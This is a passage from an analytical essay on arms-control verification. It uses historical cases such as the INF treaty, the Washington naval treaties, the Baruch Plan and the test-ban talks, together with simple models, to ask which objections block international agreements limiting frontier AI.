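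The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles is a better test, since the negotiators were still disputing inspections after they had settled the other terms. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but then realised it could not tolerate Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive plants. American critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The treaty instead allowed permanent monitoring at the gates of one missile factory on each side. At the Soviet plant, a scanner measured part of each missile inside its canister, which distinguished the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 without exposing the rest of the design. Soviet officials later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than they should have been.

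Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 on inspections of conventional forces, the chief of the general staff objected that foreigners would see the "shame" of disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe. The political leaders overruled him because they had concluded that the army was mostly hiding its own incompetence rather than protecting military secrets. Coe and Vaynman take this as evidence that the trade-off was becoming mild. It is also consistent with the new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanting an agreement more than his predecessors had and welcoming the chance to supervise his generals.

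The arms races in these three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but this figure does not measure how much of that spending an agreement would have prevented if inspections had been harmless.

### Civilian and military uses of the same technology

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe use two features of dual-use technology (technology with both military and civilian uses) to explain why exposure is tolerable for some technologies but not for others.

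One feature is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. That depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. The harder it is to tell the uses apart, the more monitoring an agreement needs. The other is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology can learn about many things besides the weapon.

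| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Best prospects; long-range missiles after 1970 | Deals possible with little or no inspection; warships |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Deals possible with intrusive inspection; nuclear technology | Worst prospects; cyber weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe apply this scheme to 24 technologies, some of which they divide into periods, making 29 episodes. They find strong support for their predictions in 23 episodes, moderate support in one, and neither support nor contradiction in five. Five episodes fall in what they call the "dead zone", where military use is hard to recognise and the technology has many other uses. The only agreement among these five is the convention on biological weapons, which has no verification. Five episodes are few, though, and Vaynman and Volpe themselves judged both how to classify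 each technology and how well its history fits their predictions.

The history of space weapons strengthens the argument, because the technology changed while the rivals stayed the same. In the 1960s, satellites had few uses and American intelligence thought it could recognise an orbiting weapon. In 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, without providing for inspections of satellites. By the late 1970s, armies relied on satellites for navigation and targeting, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons stalled, partly over whether the American space shuttle counted as one. Yet in June 1979 the same two governments signed another agreement limiting long-range missiles. The Reagan administration said in a 1984 report that a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons was impossible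 to verify, and that the disclosures involved in inspecting spacecraft could pose an "unacceptable risk".

A nuclear plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about tanks, aircraft or the rest of the economy. In 1967, West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, though they worried only about nuclear technology. They also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

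AI is not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". Military and civilian systems will probably look alike, and telling them apart may require access to their inner workings. That access could expose other weapons and commercial products that use similar algorithms. Frontier AI therefore belongs in the dead zone on both dimensions.

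That placement fits a ban on military uses better than a cap on computing power. If a cap applies to every large training run, inspectors need to know how large the run is and whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers with an old one, but not whether the model is for civilian or military use. Checking this is still difficult, but large concentrations of chips are easier to find than a military purpose in a model's code. Bans on algorithm research lack this advantage and look much more like the worst case.

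Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that the great powers of the interwar period could have made mechanised armies easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, but they would have lost the civilian benefits. A low general cap on AI would likewise make cheating easier to detect but sacrifice useful civilian systems. It would still not solve the problem of integration, since a single data centre may hold customers' records, military work and the stored parameters of a company's best models.

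Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states facing such obstacles should regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. A rule against using AI to attack hospitals, for example, would let states watch for attacks without inspecting anyone's models. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. A delayed response may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it defeats the purpose of a limit meant to prevent an irreversible catastrophe.

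### Exposure as a relative gain, and the objection in principle

Some objections about sovereignty are fears of relative gains in another form, because what inspectors learn is part of what their government gains from the agreement. Suppose an AI limit is worth 10 to each of two states, but the inspections also give one of them information worth 6, bringing its gain to 16. If the other state's sensitivity to the gap is 3, Grieco's formula values the agreement at 10 − 3 × 6, or −8, for that state, and it refuses. Its diplomats may well say that they will not tolerate foreign inspectors, yet they would accept the same inspectors if the extra information did not reach the inspectors' government.

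In a 1951 report quoted by Coe and Vaynman, the CIA compared what the United States and the Soviet Union would each learn from inspections, beyond information about the weapons themselves. It expected the United States to benefit more from a general look at the closed Soviet Union, but thought the Soviets would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research.

Neutral inspectors who report only whether a state is complying would remove this advantage if both governments trusted them. Coe and Vaynman cite the American infiltration of the UN inspection teams in Iraq as a reason a government might not. A trustworthy agency would satisfy a state that wants to keep secrets from its rival, but it could make matters worse for a state that objects to foreign authority, because it would still be an outside body with delegated powers.

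Some evidence suggests that the objection in principle matters in its own right. A top secret paper written for the US arms control agency in 1963 listed two Soviet objections to inspection. The main one was that inspectors might find targets for an attack on Soviet forces. The second was a "fundamental objection" to any source of authority on Soviet territory that the leadership did not control. In 1959 the Soviet Union complained at the United Nations that inspections might become a kind of foreign patronage. The 1963 paper is an American guess about Soviet motives and the 1959 complaint was a public statement, so neither proves much about what Soviet leaders privately believed.

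Coe and Vaynman doubt that the Soviet Union resisted inspections on principle. They note that it accepted them under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, where it had no military secrets to lose. This shows that Soviet leaders did not object to all inspections. But if sovereignty means supreme authority within a territory, accepting inspections of Antarctic bases is weak evidence about whether they objected in principle to inspections at home. The missile treaty of 1987 is stronger evidence for Coe and Vaynman's view, because it allowed American inspectors onto Soviet soil once Soviet leaders thought the exposure was harmless. By then, at least, any remaining objection in principle was weaker than their wish for a deal.

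A moderate objection in principle can still matter when the benefits of a deal are small. In the earlier example, suppose that inspections reveal nothing useful but the host values its lost authority at 3. The agreement then saves 7 instead of 10, and the detection needed to deter cheating rises from 50% to 76%. The host would therefore have to admit more inspectors, partly because it objects to them. If it valued its authority at more than 4.5, the agreement would save less than the 5.5 that cheating offers, and no amount of inspection would make a deal possible. A government might also object in principle to an agreement without inspectors. Finke's council could set the ceiling on training runs without visiting any laboratories, and a government might still refuse to let it decide.

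## How to tell which objection is at work

A government that rejects a treaty that would freeze its rival's lead and send inspectors into its data centres might object to either feature, or both. One way to find out is to offer the same treaty with a single change. If the government accepts once inspectors are kept out of the data centres, the obstacle was intrusion. If it accepts once the limits are equal, the obstacle was the gap in gains. If it accepts once cheating is easier to detect, the obstacle was fear of cheating.

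Nobody can experiment on governments at will, but negotiators revise their drafts and states sometimes respond differently to similar proposals, which can help show what they object to. Coe and Vaynman compare two ways to stop a state from building nuclear weapons. A ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, requires inspections of a few large plants, while a ban on turning that material into weapons could require inspections of many military bases, because the work is easy to disguise as conventional explosives testing. A state that accepts the first ban but rejects the second is probably protecting its bases from inspection. A state that wants a bomb, or resents ranking below its nuclear-armed rivals, has reason to reject both.

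For a similar comparison in AI, Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines the United States and China declaring their large training runs in advance and letting each other monitor them, without capping their size. A state that accepted this arrangement but refused a cap with the same monitoring would be objecting to the cap itself. Refusing both would be harder to interpret. The state might want to protect its secrets, but Daley points out that a leading state expecting a decisive advantage would also lose by declaring its runs, because that would warn its rival.

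The test for relative gains depends on who is ahead, because parity appeals mainly to a lagging state. A leading state may instead make an offer that doesn't address relative gains. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses "sovereignty guarantees", under which a leading state would credibly promise not to develop technology that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents. The leading state could otherwise keep advancing, and lagging states might be at a massive economic and technological disadvantage by the time unforeseen technologies appeared. A lagging state that believed the promise and still refused the offer would be worried about relative gains.

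The American debate over nuclear testing offers a test of whether better detection was enough. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. American officials later described Soviet violations as "likely", and some senators doubted that seismologists could measure the explosions accurately. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the treaty provided for an exchange of technical data that would have reduced this uncertainty, but only after ratification. The United States did not seek ratification, and the exchange did not take place until 1988. The Soviet Union stopped testing for 19 months from August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent, but the Reagan administration declined to join. By 1990 the two governments had agreed on new verification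 procedures and the Senate had approved the treaty, but the Bush administration said it needed more time, without specifying how much, before it could consider tighter limits.

Van der Vink and Paine conclude that doubts about verification were largely a pretext for continuing to test new weapons. Paine worked for an environmental group, and the article is openly critical of testing, but the sequence of events supports its main point, since better detection did not make the administration willing to accept tighter limits. The administration may have wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, or simply because it valued the weapons.

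The table sets out the behaviour to expect from each objection. It lists exposure and foreign authority separately.

| Objection | Expected behaviour | Fitting remedy | Effect of the wrong remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative gains | Tolerates inspectors if the terms protect its position | Parity for a lagging state; compensation for a leading one | Discreet checks leave the gap unchanged; better detection may confirm it |
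| Exposure of secrets | Prefers unequal limits with remote checks to equal limits with on-site ones | Remote checks, or trusted inspectors who report only on compliance | Parity leaves the secrets exposed; more thorough inspections expose more |
| Foreign authority | Accepts rules it can interpret and revise itself | Decisions by the parties; a right to leave | A neutral agency adds to the authority it dislikes |
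| Cheating | Asks for more inspection and accepts it at home | Better detection and a faster response | Parity does not stop cheating; less intrusive checks may make it easier |
| Doubt about the danger | Rejects every version and suggests few improvements | Evidence about the danger; a trial period | Better terms reduce the cost of a treaty that still seems pointless |

### Four versions of one treaty

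An example with invented numbers shows how these objections interact. Let a state's value for a treaty be:

Value = gain − k × gap − s × intrusion − expected loss from cheating

As in Grieco's formula, k is the state's sensitivity to a gap in gains, while s is its sensitivity to intrusion. The state accepts any treaty with a value above zero.

The state gains 10 from the treaty. Freezing the rival's lead creates a gap of 4, while parity creates none. On-site checks have an intrusion of 5 and leave an expected cheating loss of 1. Remote checks are the alternative. They have an intrusion of only 1, but they miss more cheating, so the expected loss is 3. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests such checks for sensitive sites, using satellite images, studies of power infrastructure and supply-chain records.

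A rivalrous state, with k = 3 and s = 0.5, and a secretive state, with k = 0.5 and s = 3, would value the four possible treaties as follows:

| Treaty | Rivalrous state | Secretive state |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze, on-site checks | −5.5 | −8 |
| Freeze, remote checks | −5.5 | 2 |
| Parity, on-site checks | 6.5 | −6 |
| Parity, remote checks | 6.5 | 4 |

Both states reject a freeze with on-site checks, and their diplomats could give the same reasons for doing so. The rivalrous state accepts either treaty with parity. It is indifferent between on-site and remote checks because remote checks reduce its intrusion cost by 2 but raise its cheating loss by 2. The secretive state accepts either treaty with remote checks, even if its rival keeps the lead.

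Now suppose remote checks are easier to fool, and the cheating loss under them rises to 8. The secretive state now values a freeze with remote checks at −3 and parity with remote checks at −1, so it refuses all four treaties. It would accept parity if better remote checks brought the loss below 7, and even a freeze if they brought it below 5, so an observer would be wrong to conclude from its refusals that it opposes any limit on AI. The rivalrous state still accepts both parity treaties, although its value for the one with remote checks falls to 1.5.

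At a cheating loss of 6, the secretive state rejects the freeze with remote checks, which it values at −1, and accepts parity with remote checks, which it values at 1. Parity removes only the gap, the smallest of the state's three objections, which accounted for a loss of 2, compared with 3 for intrusion and 6 for cheating. When a state has several objections, the change that persuades it to sign may address only a minor one. Negotiators can be content with that, but it would mislead anyone trying to predict how the state will respond to the next treaty.

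### What spoils the tests

Governments have reasons to misstate their objections. As Fearon notes, a government can bluff because only it knows the worst terms it would accept. *The politics of verification*, a chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives an example from the SALT I talks. President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles that carry several warheads for separate targets. His chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, later wrote that Nixon must have known the demand had little chance of success.

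How often a government demands intrusive monitoring is a poor measure of its willingness to be inspected. In a compilation cited by SIPRI, 20 of 22 American arms control proposals included intrusive monitoring, compared with 6 of 9 Soviet ones. Yet William Colby, a former head of the CIA, doubted that the arms manufacturer Lockheed would like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops. SIPRI also warns against treating every complaint about verification as a pretext, since most arms control proposals raised some genuine concerns about it.

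Domestic opponents can use genuine doubts in the same way. Daley expects some demands in AI talks to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". One way to detect them is to grant a demand and see whether another replaces it. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) likewise suggests that a government can learn about the other side's bluffs by negotiating. But a change of position can also be sincere, as when the United States dropped its demand for anytime, anywhere inspections.

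Sometimes a state objects to a treaty for reasons unrelated to its terms. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, suggests that some Russian officials would want to save nuclear arms control as a bargaining chip for talks on Ukraine. Changing the inspections or weapons limits would not reveal such a motive.

A state's reasons for signing an agreement can be as hard to identify as its reasons for refusing one. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once. For example, supporters of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences advanced disarmament, stability and national advantage together. Accepting unequal terms also doesn't prove that a state is indifferent to them. Egel and Vaynman cite the Treaty of Versailles, under which Germany disarmed in exchange for remaining a sovereign country.

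The transparency–security trade-off also makes it difficult to change only one feature of a treaty. Daley fears that AI will worsen the trade-off, because better analysis could reveal a laboratory's schedule from data submitted only to prove compliance. Barnett mentions that states that do not trust chip monitoring could, as a last resort, switch off the chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power. This would make cheating with those chips much harder, but it would also end their economic benefits. A state that refused might be reacting to its smaller gain from the treaty.

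Different parts of a government may have different objections. Before the 1974 treaty limiting nuclear tests, the head of the American arms control agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons. Richard Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150 after learning that the defence secretary insisted on it. According to van der Vink and Paine, seismic stations abroad could readily monitor all three levels, so these officials mostly disagreed about how much testing to give up. Later presidents left the treaty unratified for opposite reasons. Jimmy Carter wanted a complete ban and thought a Senate debate on the weaker treaty might endanger it, while Ronald Reagan's administration wanted to avoid one.

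Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, partly because their leaders tend to believe in advanced AI and expect large personal rewards from it. The companies also have different secrets to protect than the government does. Hiding the location of military chips would satisfy a defence ministry but not a laboratory that wants to protect its training methods. A test meant to identify the state's objections may therefore reveal only those of whoever was able to block the treaty.

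### When a government doubts the danger

Weisiger argues that leaders won't negotiate seriously about how to enforce an agreement until they see serious harm in having none. The gain of 10 in the example assumes such harm. A government that doubts frontier AI is dangerous might put the gain at 2. The rivalrous state would then value its best treaty at −1.5 and the secretive state at −4, even with the original remote checks. Both would refuse all four treaties, and neither parity nor discretion would change their minds.

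If alarm about AI raised the gain to 20, both states would accept all four, including the freeze with on-site checks. Someone comparing two rounds of talks can therefore credit a new inspection scheme with a success that came from a change in beliefs.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model how strong the belief in danger has to be. Two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe victory is worth 1, and a loss of control costs both states C. If the other state pauses, a state prefers to pause too when:

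C ≥ (W/r)(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P) − 1

Here W is the winner's advantage, r is the risk of losing control if a racing state wins, B measures how much racing speeds a state up, and P is its chance of winning if both make the same choice. Roussel and colleagues set r at 15%. In one of their cases, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and B is 1.5. For two equally capable states, the threshold for C is then about 1.6, so a government would pause alongside its rival only if it considered losing control at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Below that threshold, it would race even with perfect proof that its rival had paused. It would pause while its rival raced only if C were above about 8.9. Verification therefore matters most to governments between these two thresholds.

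If W falls to 0.7, so that the loser keeps some of the benefits, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8. A government that puts C at 1 would refuse a pause at the higher W and accept it at 0.7. It refuses both because its estimate of the danger is modest and because the penalty for losing is large, and a change in either could reverse its decision. A pause in this model also preserves the existing lead. If one state has a 73% chance of winning, its threshold for joining a pause is 0.4, while the other state's is 2.8.

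In the model, both states have the same C and each is a single rational actor. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs and domestic politics to future work, although either could determine whether a real government accepts a pause. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

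A government that doubts the danger of superintelligence can appear to distrust its rival. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. If nothing else mattered, the United States would hold back once verification reduced China's chance below 10%. A government that put its own risk at 1% would need verification to reduce that chance below 1%. It might therefore demand nearly perfect inspections even if it trusted China as much as other governments did.

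Offering a right to leave can help show whether a government is unsure that frontier AI is dangerous or certain that it is not. Finke expects states to want a plausible way out of an AI agreement because their assessments of the risks and benefits may change faster than in other fields. An unsure government might try a limit it could leave after a year, whereas one certain there is no danger would gain nothing from the trial. But a right to leave would also appeal to a government that dislikes foreign authority, and it could alarm one that expects its rival to leave first.

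## Past negotiations: inspection disputes and disputes over rank

The Washington Naval Treaty allowed any member to terminate it on two years' notice, and Japan did so in December 1934, after the United States and Britain had refused to let it build a navy as large as theirs. No foreign inspector had entered a Japanese shipyard under the treaty, so the case comes unusually close to isolating the effect of rank. Inspection and rank are harder to separate in the 1946 American plan to control atomic energy and in the nuclear test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963. In 2001 the United States rejected two agreements within months of each other, one with intrusive inspections and one with hardly any.

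### Naval limits without inspectors

The Washington treaty of February 1922 set a ratio for battleships and battlecruisers. For every 5 tons that the United States and Britain could each keep, Japan could keep 3, and France and Italy 1.75 each. Once the powers had scrapped their surplus ships and replaced the old ones, the United States and Britain would have 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000. Each government reported its own figures.

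Japan's naval staff had wanted 70% of the American total instead of 60%. They reckoned that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack Japan would have to be about one and a half times as strong as the defending fleet. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70%, just under that threshold, and 1.67 times the size at 60%. The staff therefore believed that Japan could defend itself at 70% but not at 60%.

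Japan nevertheless accepted 60%. Its navy was consuming close to a third of the national budget, and the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, did not believe Japan could win a building race against the United States. American codebreakers had also read a telegram in which Tokyo told its delegates they could settle for 60%, so the American negotiators knew they could insist on that figure.

In return, the United States and Britain promised Japan not to strengthen their fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes the limits on battleships and bases as an attempt to give the defender an advantage in the Pacific. Without strong bases nearby, a larger American fleet would have struggled to fight in Japanese waters. This fits Powell's argument that a state can tolerate a gap that its rival cannot easily use against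 it.

In 1930 the London Naval Treaty extended the limits to smaller warships. Japan obtained almost 70% of the American tonnage in these classes overall and equality in submarines, but only 60% in heavy cruisers. The civilian government signed the treaty despite the objections of the naval general staff. That November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died of his wounds the next year.

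By 1934 Japan was asking for a "common upper limit", the same maximum for every major navy. It also proposed to abolish aircraft carriers and make deep cuts in battleships, which it called offensive weapons. The Americans replied that they had two oceans to defend, and the British that they had a worldwide empire, so equal totals would make Japan the strongest power in the western Pacific. Each side wanted terms that would favour it in the waters where they were most likely to fight. Such arguments were common at the time. Coe and Vaynman cite historical accounts in which each state classed the weapons it relied on most as defensive, but they found little sign that the distinction decided which weapons the powers agreed to limit.

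Japan walked out of a second London conference in January 1936, having refused even to exchange building plans unless the other powers granted it equality. It had some reason for secrecy by then, because it was designing battleships of about 64,000 tons, far above the treaty limit of 35,000. It had also built cruisers heavier than it declared. But the treaties ended because Japan openly left them over the ratio between the fleets, not because its rivals suspected cheating.

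Historians disagree about why Japan found the ratio intolerable after living with it for more than a decade. Some stress strategy, since the naval staff never abandoned its calculation about an attacking fleet. Others stress status. A Japanese diplomat reportedly said that 5:5:3 sounded to his countrymen like "Rolls-Royce, Rolls-Royce, Ford". A third explanation is that officers who hated the treaties had forced many of the navy's moderates into retirement by 1934. Japan had also occupied Manchuria in 1931 and left the League of Nations, and a government planning further conquests might have refused any limit that the United States could accept.

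The other powers never offered equality, so nobody knows whether Japan would have stayed for it. The consequences of leaving count against the idea that Japan simply wanted the best ratio it could get. In 1941 its planners estimated that their fleet was about 70% as strong as the American one and expected this to fall to around 30% by 1944, as new American ships entered service. A government that cared only about relative strength and foresaw such a race would have kept the treaty ratio of 60%. Japan's leaders either misjudged the alternative or cared about rank for reasons other than naval strength.

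### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The Soviet Union raised objections about both inspection and rank when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. At the time, only the United States had atomic bombs. It had about half a dozen in mid-1946, according to *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986) by Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had advised the French delegation at the UN Atomic Energy Commission.

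The American representative on the commission, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan in a speech on 14 June, reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, and would inspect and license the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once an adequate system of control was working. Well before then, the authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium.

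This order of events favoured the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call it a "hidden U.S. veto" in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which draws lessons from the episode for technologies such as AI. The Soviet Union would reveal its resources at the start, whereas the United States would give up little until late in the process and could stop before then. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected at the time that the plan required the Soviet Union to show its only two cards immediately, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium supplies.

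The American monopoly also made inspection more dangerous for the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe note that inspectors could have revealed the location of mines and plants and so helped the United States to attack them. The Soviet Union could not have retaliated with atomic bombs of its own. The same information would have been less threatening if neither side had the bomb, or if both did. The Soviet objections to exposure and to inferior rank therefore partly overlapped, and a remedy for one would have eased the other.

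Soviet officials publicly combined fears about relative gains with objections about sovereignty. In March 1947 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, accused the United States of trying to monopolise atomic energy and said that the proposed authority would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs, according to the newspaper report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (Papers Past). Moscow would not have seen the authority as neutral either. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a Soviet scientific adviser, expected any such organisation to be American in practice.

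American officials thought the real dispute was about inspection. Smith (1946), the ambassador in Moscow, called it "the basic issue" and thought Gromyko's counterproposal was meant to obscure it. He suggested offering to discuss control of all weapons if this led to unhampered inspection, provided that Washington could make the offer sincerely. A refusal, he wrote, would expose the Soviet Union's pretensions. Smith was both judging Soviet motives and planning to embarrass Moscow, so it is difficult to treat the American emphasis on inspection as a neutral diagnosis.

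### What the Soviet Union offered later

Gromyko's first proposal, made five days after Baruch's speech, was a ban on atomic weapons with no foreign inspectors. In July he told a committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*. He later called the American proposals unacceptable "either as a whole or in their separate parts", according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history.

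The Soviet position then changed. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes papers from Stalin's files in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported in November 1946 that the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals for omitting international control. He suggested adding permanent control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved two days later. In June 1947, Gromyko presented a detailed plan for an international commission to inspect mines and atomic plants periodically. Its staff could weigh and analyse materials, check accounts, and carry out special investigations when they suspected a violation.

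| | Baruch Plan, June 1946 | Soviet proposal, June 1946 | Soviet proposal, June 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who runs dangerous plants** | International authority | States | States |
| **Foreign inspection** | Constant, through management, with searches for secret sites | None | Periodic, with special investigations on suspicion |
| **When American bombs go** | After control is working | Within three months of the ban taking effect | Ban in force before states conclude the treaty on control |
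| **Security Council veto** | Removed for punishment of violators | Kept | Kept |

The table shows that the Soviet Union made a concession on inspection but almost none on the order of events. It still ruled out continuous inspection, which it regarded as a form of management, and still wanted the United States to disarm before inspectors arrived. The day after the 1947 proposal, Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues that the chance of agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. The Western majority never treated the proposal as a basis for negotiation and rejected it in April 1948 by 9 votes to 2, partly because periodic visits would not reliably find secret plants. Soviet delegates complained that the Americans cared less about inspection once the Soviet Union had offered some.

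Judging by how a state with each objection would be expected to behave, this looks more like a dispute about rank than one about inspectors. The Soviet Union made concessions on inspection but kept insisting that the United States disarm early. However, it promised to admit inspectors only after the United States had destroyed its bombs, so it would not have to admit any while the United States kept them. Goldschmidt thought it possible that Soviet leaders made the offer because they were sure that the West would refuse. They could have shown that they meant it by admitting a few inspectors first, and the United States could have tested them by offering to disarm earlier, but neither did.

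### Whether one remedy could have saved it

If the United States had accepted the gentler inspections of 1947 but kept Baruch's order of events, the Soviet Union would have had less to fear from foreign managers on its territory. Its objection about rank would have remained, because it would still have had to stop work on its own bomb while the Americans kept theirs. The American fear of cheating would have grown, because the United States would have had to trust a system that its experts thought a determined state could evade.

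Baruch based his plan on an American report of March 1946, which proposed spreading the international authority's plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would be far ahead if the agreement collapsed and each government seized the plants on its soil. Baruch kept the idea of spreading them. But even if the two sides had disarmed in step under his inspections, the United States would have kept its lead in experience, since American engineers had already built bombs and Soviet ones had not. The first Soviet reactor did not start until Christmas Eve 1946.

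Atomic equality would also have looked unequal to the United States, which was shrinking its army and relied on the bomb to offset the larger Soviet forces in Europe. Giving up the bomb would have left the Soviet Union stronger there. Zaidi and Dafoe include parity in both atomic and conventional forces among the remote circumstances that might have made a deal possible. Even with such parity, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign managers, which Stalin opposed.

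Neither remedy would likely have been enough on its own. Zaidi and Dafoe go further and call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes would each have been enough to produce it. The two governments had conflicting aims in Europe and Asia, and Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb in August 1945. Many American officials were confident of staying ahead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. A government that expects to keep its lead sees little reason to trade it away. The American lead ended sooner than these officials expected, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

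Goldschmidt, who had helped draft the statement rejecting the Soviet plan, later wondered whether he and his colleagues had missed a unique chance. He did not think either power would have given up the bomb in 1948, but he hoped serious talks might have led to an early agreement in which only two states had nuclear weapons, and few of them. He pointed out that the arguments against the 1947 plan would also have ruled out the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which relies on periodic inspection. However, that treaty binds states without the bomb, and the five that had it kept theirs. Its success shows that governments will accept such inspections, but it is little evidence of whether two rivals would disarm under them.

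Historians also disagree about whether the proposals were sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch may have toughened the plan to protect the United States if it failed, to keep private companies in the industry, or to avoid looking like a messenger for other people's ideas. They also mention a historian who regards the plan as a deliberate propaganda ploy. By June 1948, one of the State Department's stated aims was to call the world's attention to the Soviet refusal. This is weak evidence of American motives in 1946, when some of the plan's original designers believed it could work. On the Soviet side, Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his. If Gromyko was right, the two sides were negotiating over terms that neither leader expected to carry out.

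### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear test-ban talks produced a much narrower disagreement. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened them in Geneva in October 1958, hoping to end all nuclear tests. Monitoring stations could detect explosions in the air from far away, but a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The two Western governments therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors.

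The Soviet Union replied that such visits should be voluntary. Coe and Vaynman quote an account of the Soviet position that compulsory inspections would collect information unrelated to testing and were "in short, espionage". In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, nonetheless accepted the idea of a fixed yearly quota, which the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had suggested. The two sides then argued over the number. In 1960 the Americans wanted about 20 visits a year and the Soviet Union offered three. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven. Khrushchev had by then withdrawn his offer during the talks and revived it at two or three.

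The number of inspections mattered to a government worried about cheating, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose seismographs recorded 70 unexplained tremors a year in the Soviet Union, and one was a secret test. If inspectors chose sites at random, they would have a 10% chance of reaching the right one with seven visits and a 4% chance with three. If five of the tremors were secret tests, the chances of catching at least one would be 42% and 20%. Real inspectors would do better because they would visit the most suspicious sites first, but they would still miss more tests with three visits than with seven.

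It is harder to explain why four extra visits would have been intolerable to the Soviet Union. A visit to a remote earthquake zone reveals little about missile bases elsewhere, and seven visits would not have exposed much of so large a country. The exposure depended more on how much ground the inspectors could cover, whether they could bring their own aircraft and who chose the route than on the number of visits. In early 1963 the Americans wanted to discuss these details, but the Soviet Union wanted to settle the number first.

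The charge of espionage was still reasonable. American U-2 aircraft had been photographing Soviet territory since 1956, and Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. The Soviet Union also had a weakness to hide. At the start of the 1960s it had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States, far fewer than Khrushchev had implied. If inspectors had helped reveal this, he would have lost a bargaining advantage and American planners would have learned where to aim. As in 1946, the Soviet Union wanted secrecy partly because it was behind.

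Some historians think that the two sides came close to a complete test ban and missed it through misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had indicated that two to four visits would be enough. Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev persuaded his colleagues to offer two or three, and felt tricked when the Americans did not accept. Other historians doubt that a compromise of, say, five visits would have produced a treaty. The US Senate had to approve any treaty by a two-thirds majority and might have rejected one that allowed so few visits, and weapons scientists and military leaders on both sides wanted to continue testing.

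### The partial ban

In August 1963 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not ban underground tests and did not provide for inspections. Each state could check the others' compliance with equipment outside their territory.

Dropping inspections made it possible for the Soviet Union to sign the 1963 test ban treaty, but the same concession had not been enough two years earlier. The United States and Britain had offered to ban atmospheric tests without inspections in September 1961, and they proposed a similar partial treaty in August 1962. Khrushchev rejected both. By the summer of 1963, the Soviet Union had completed a large series of atmospheric tests, the Cuban missile crisis had brought the superpowers close to war, the Soviet quarrel with China had become public, and public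 alarm about radioactive fallout had grown.

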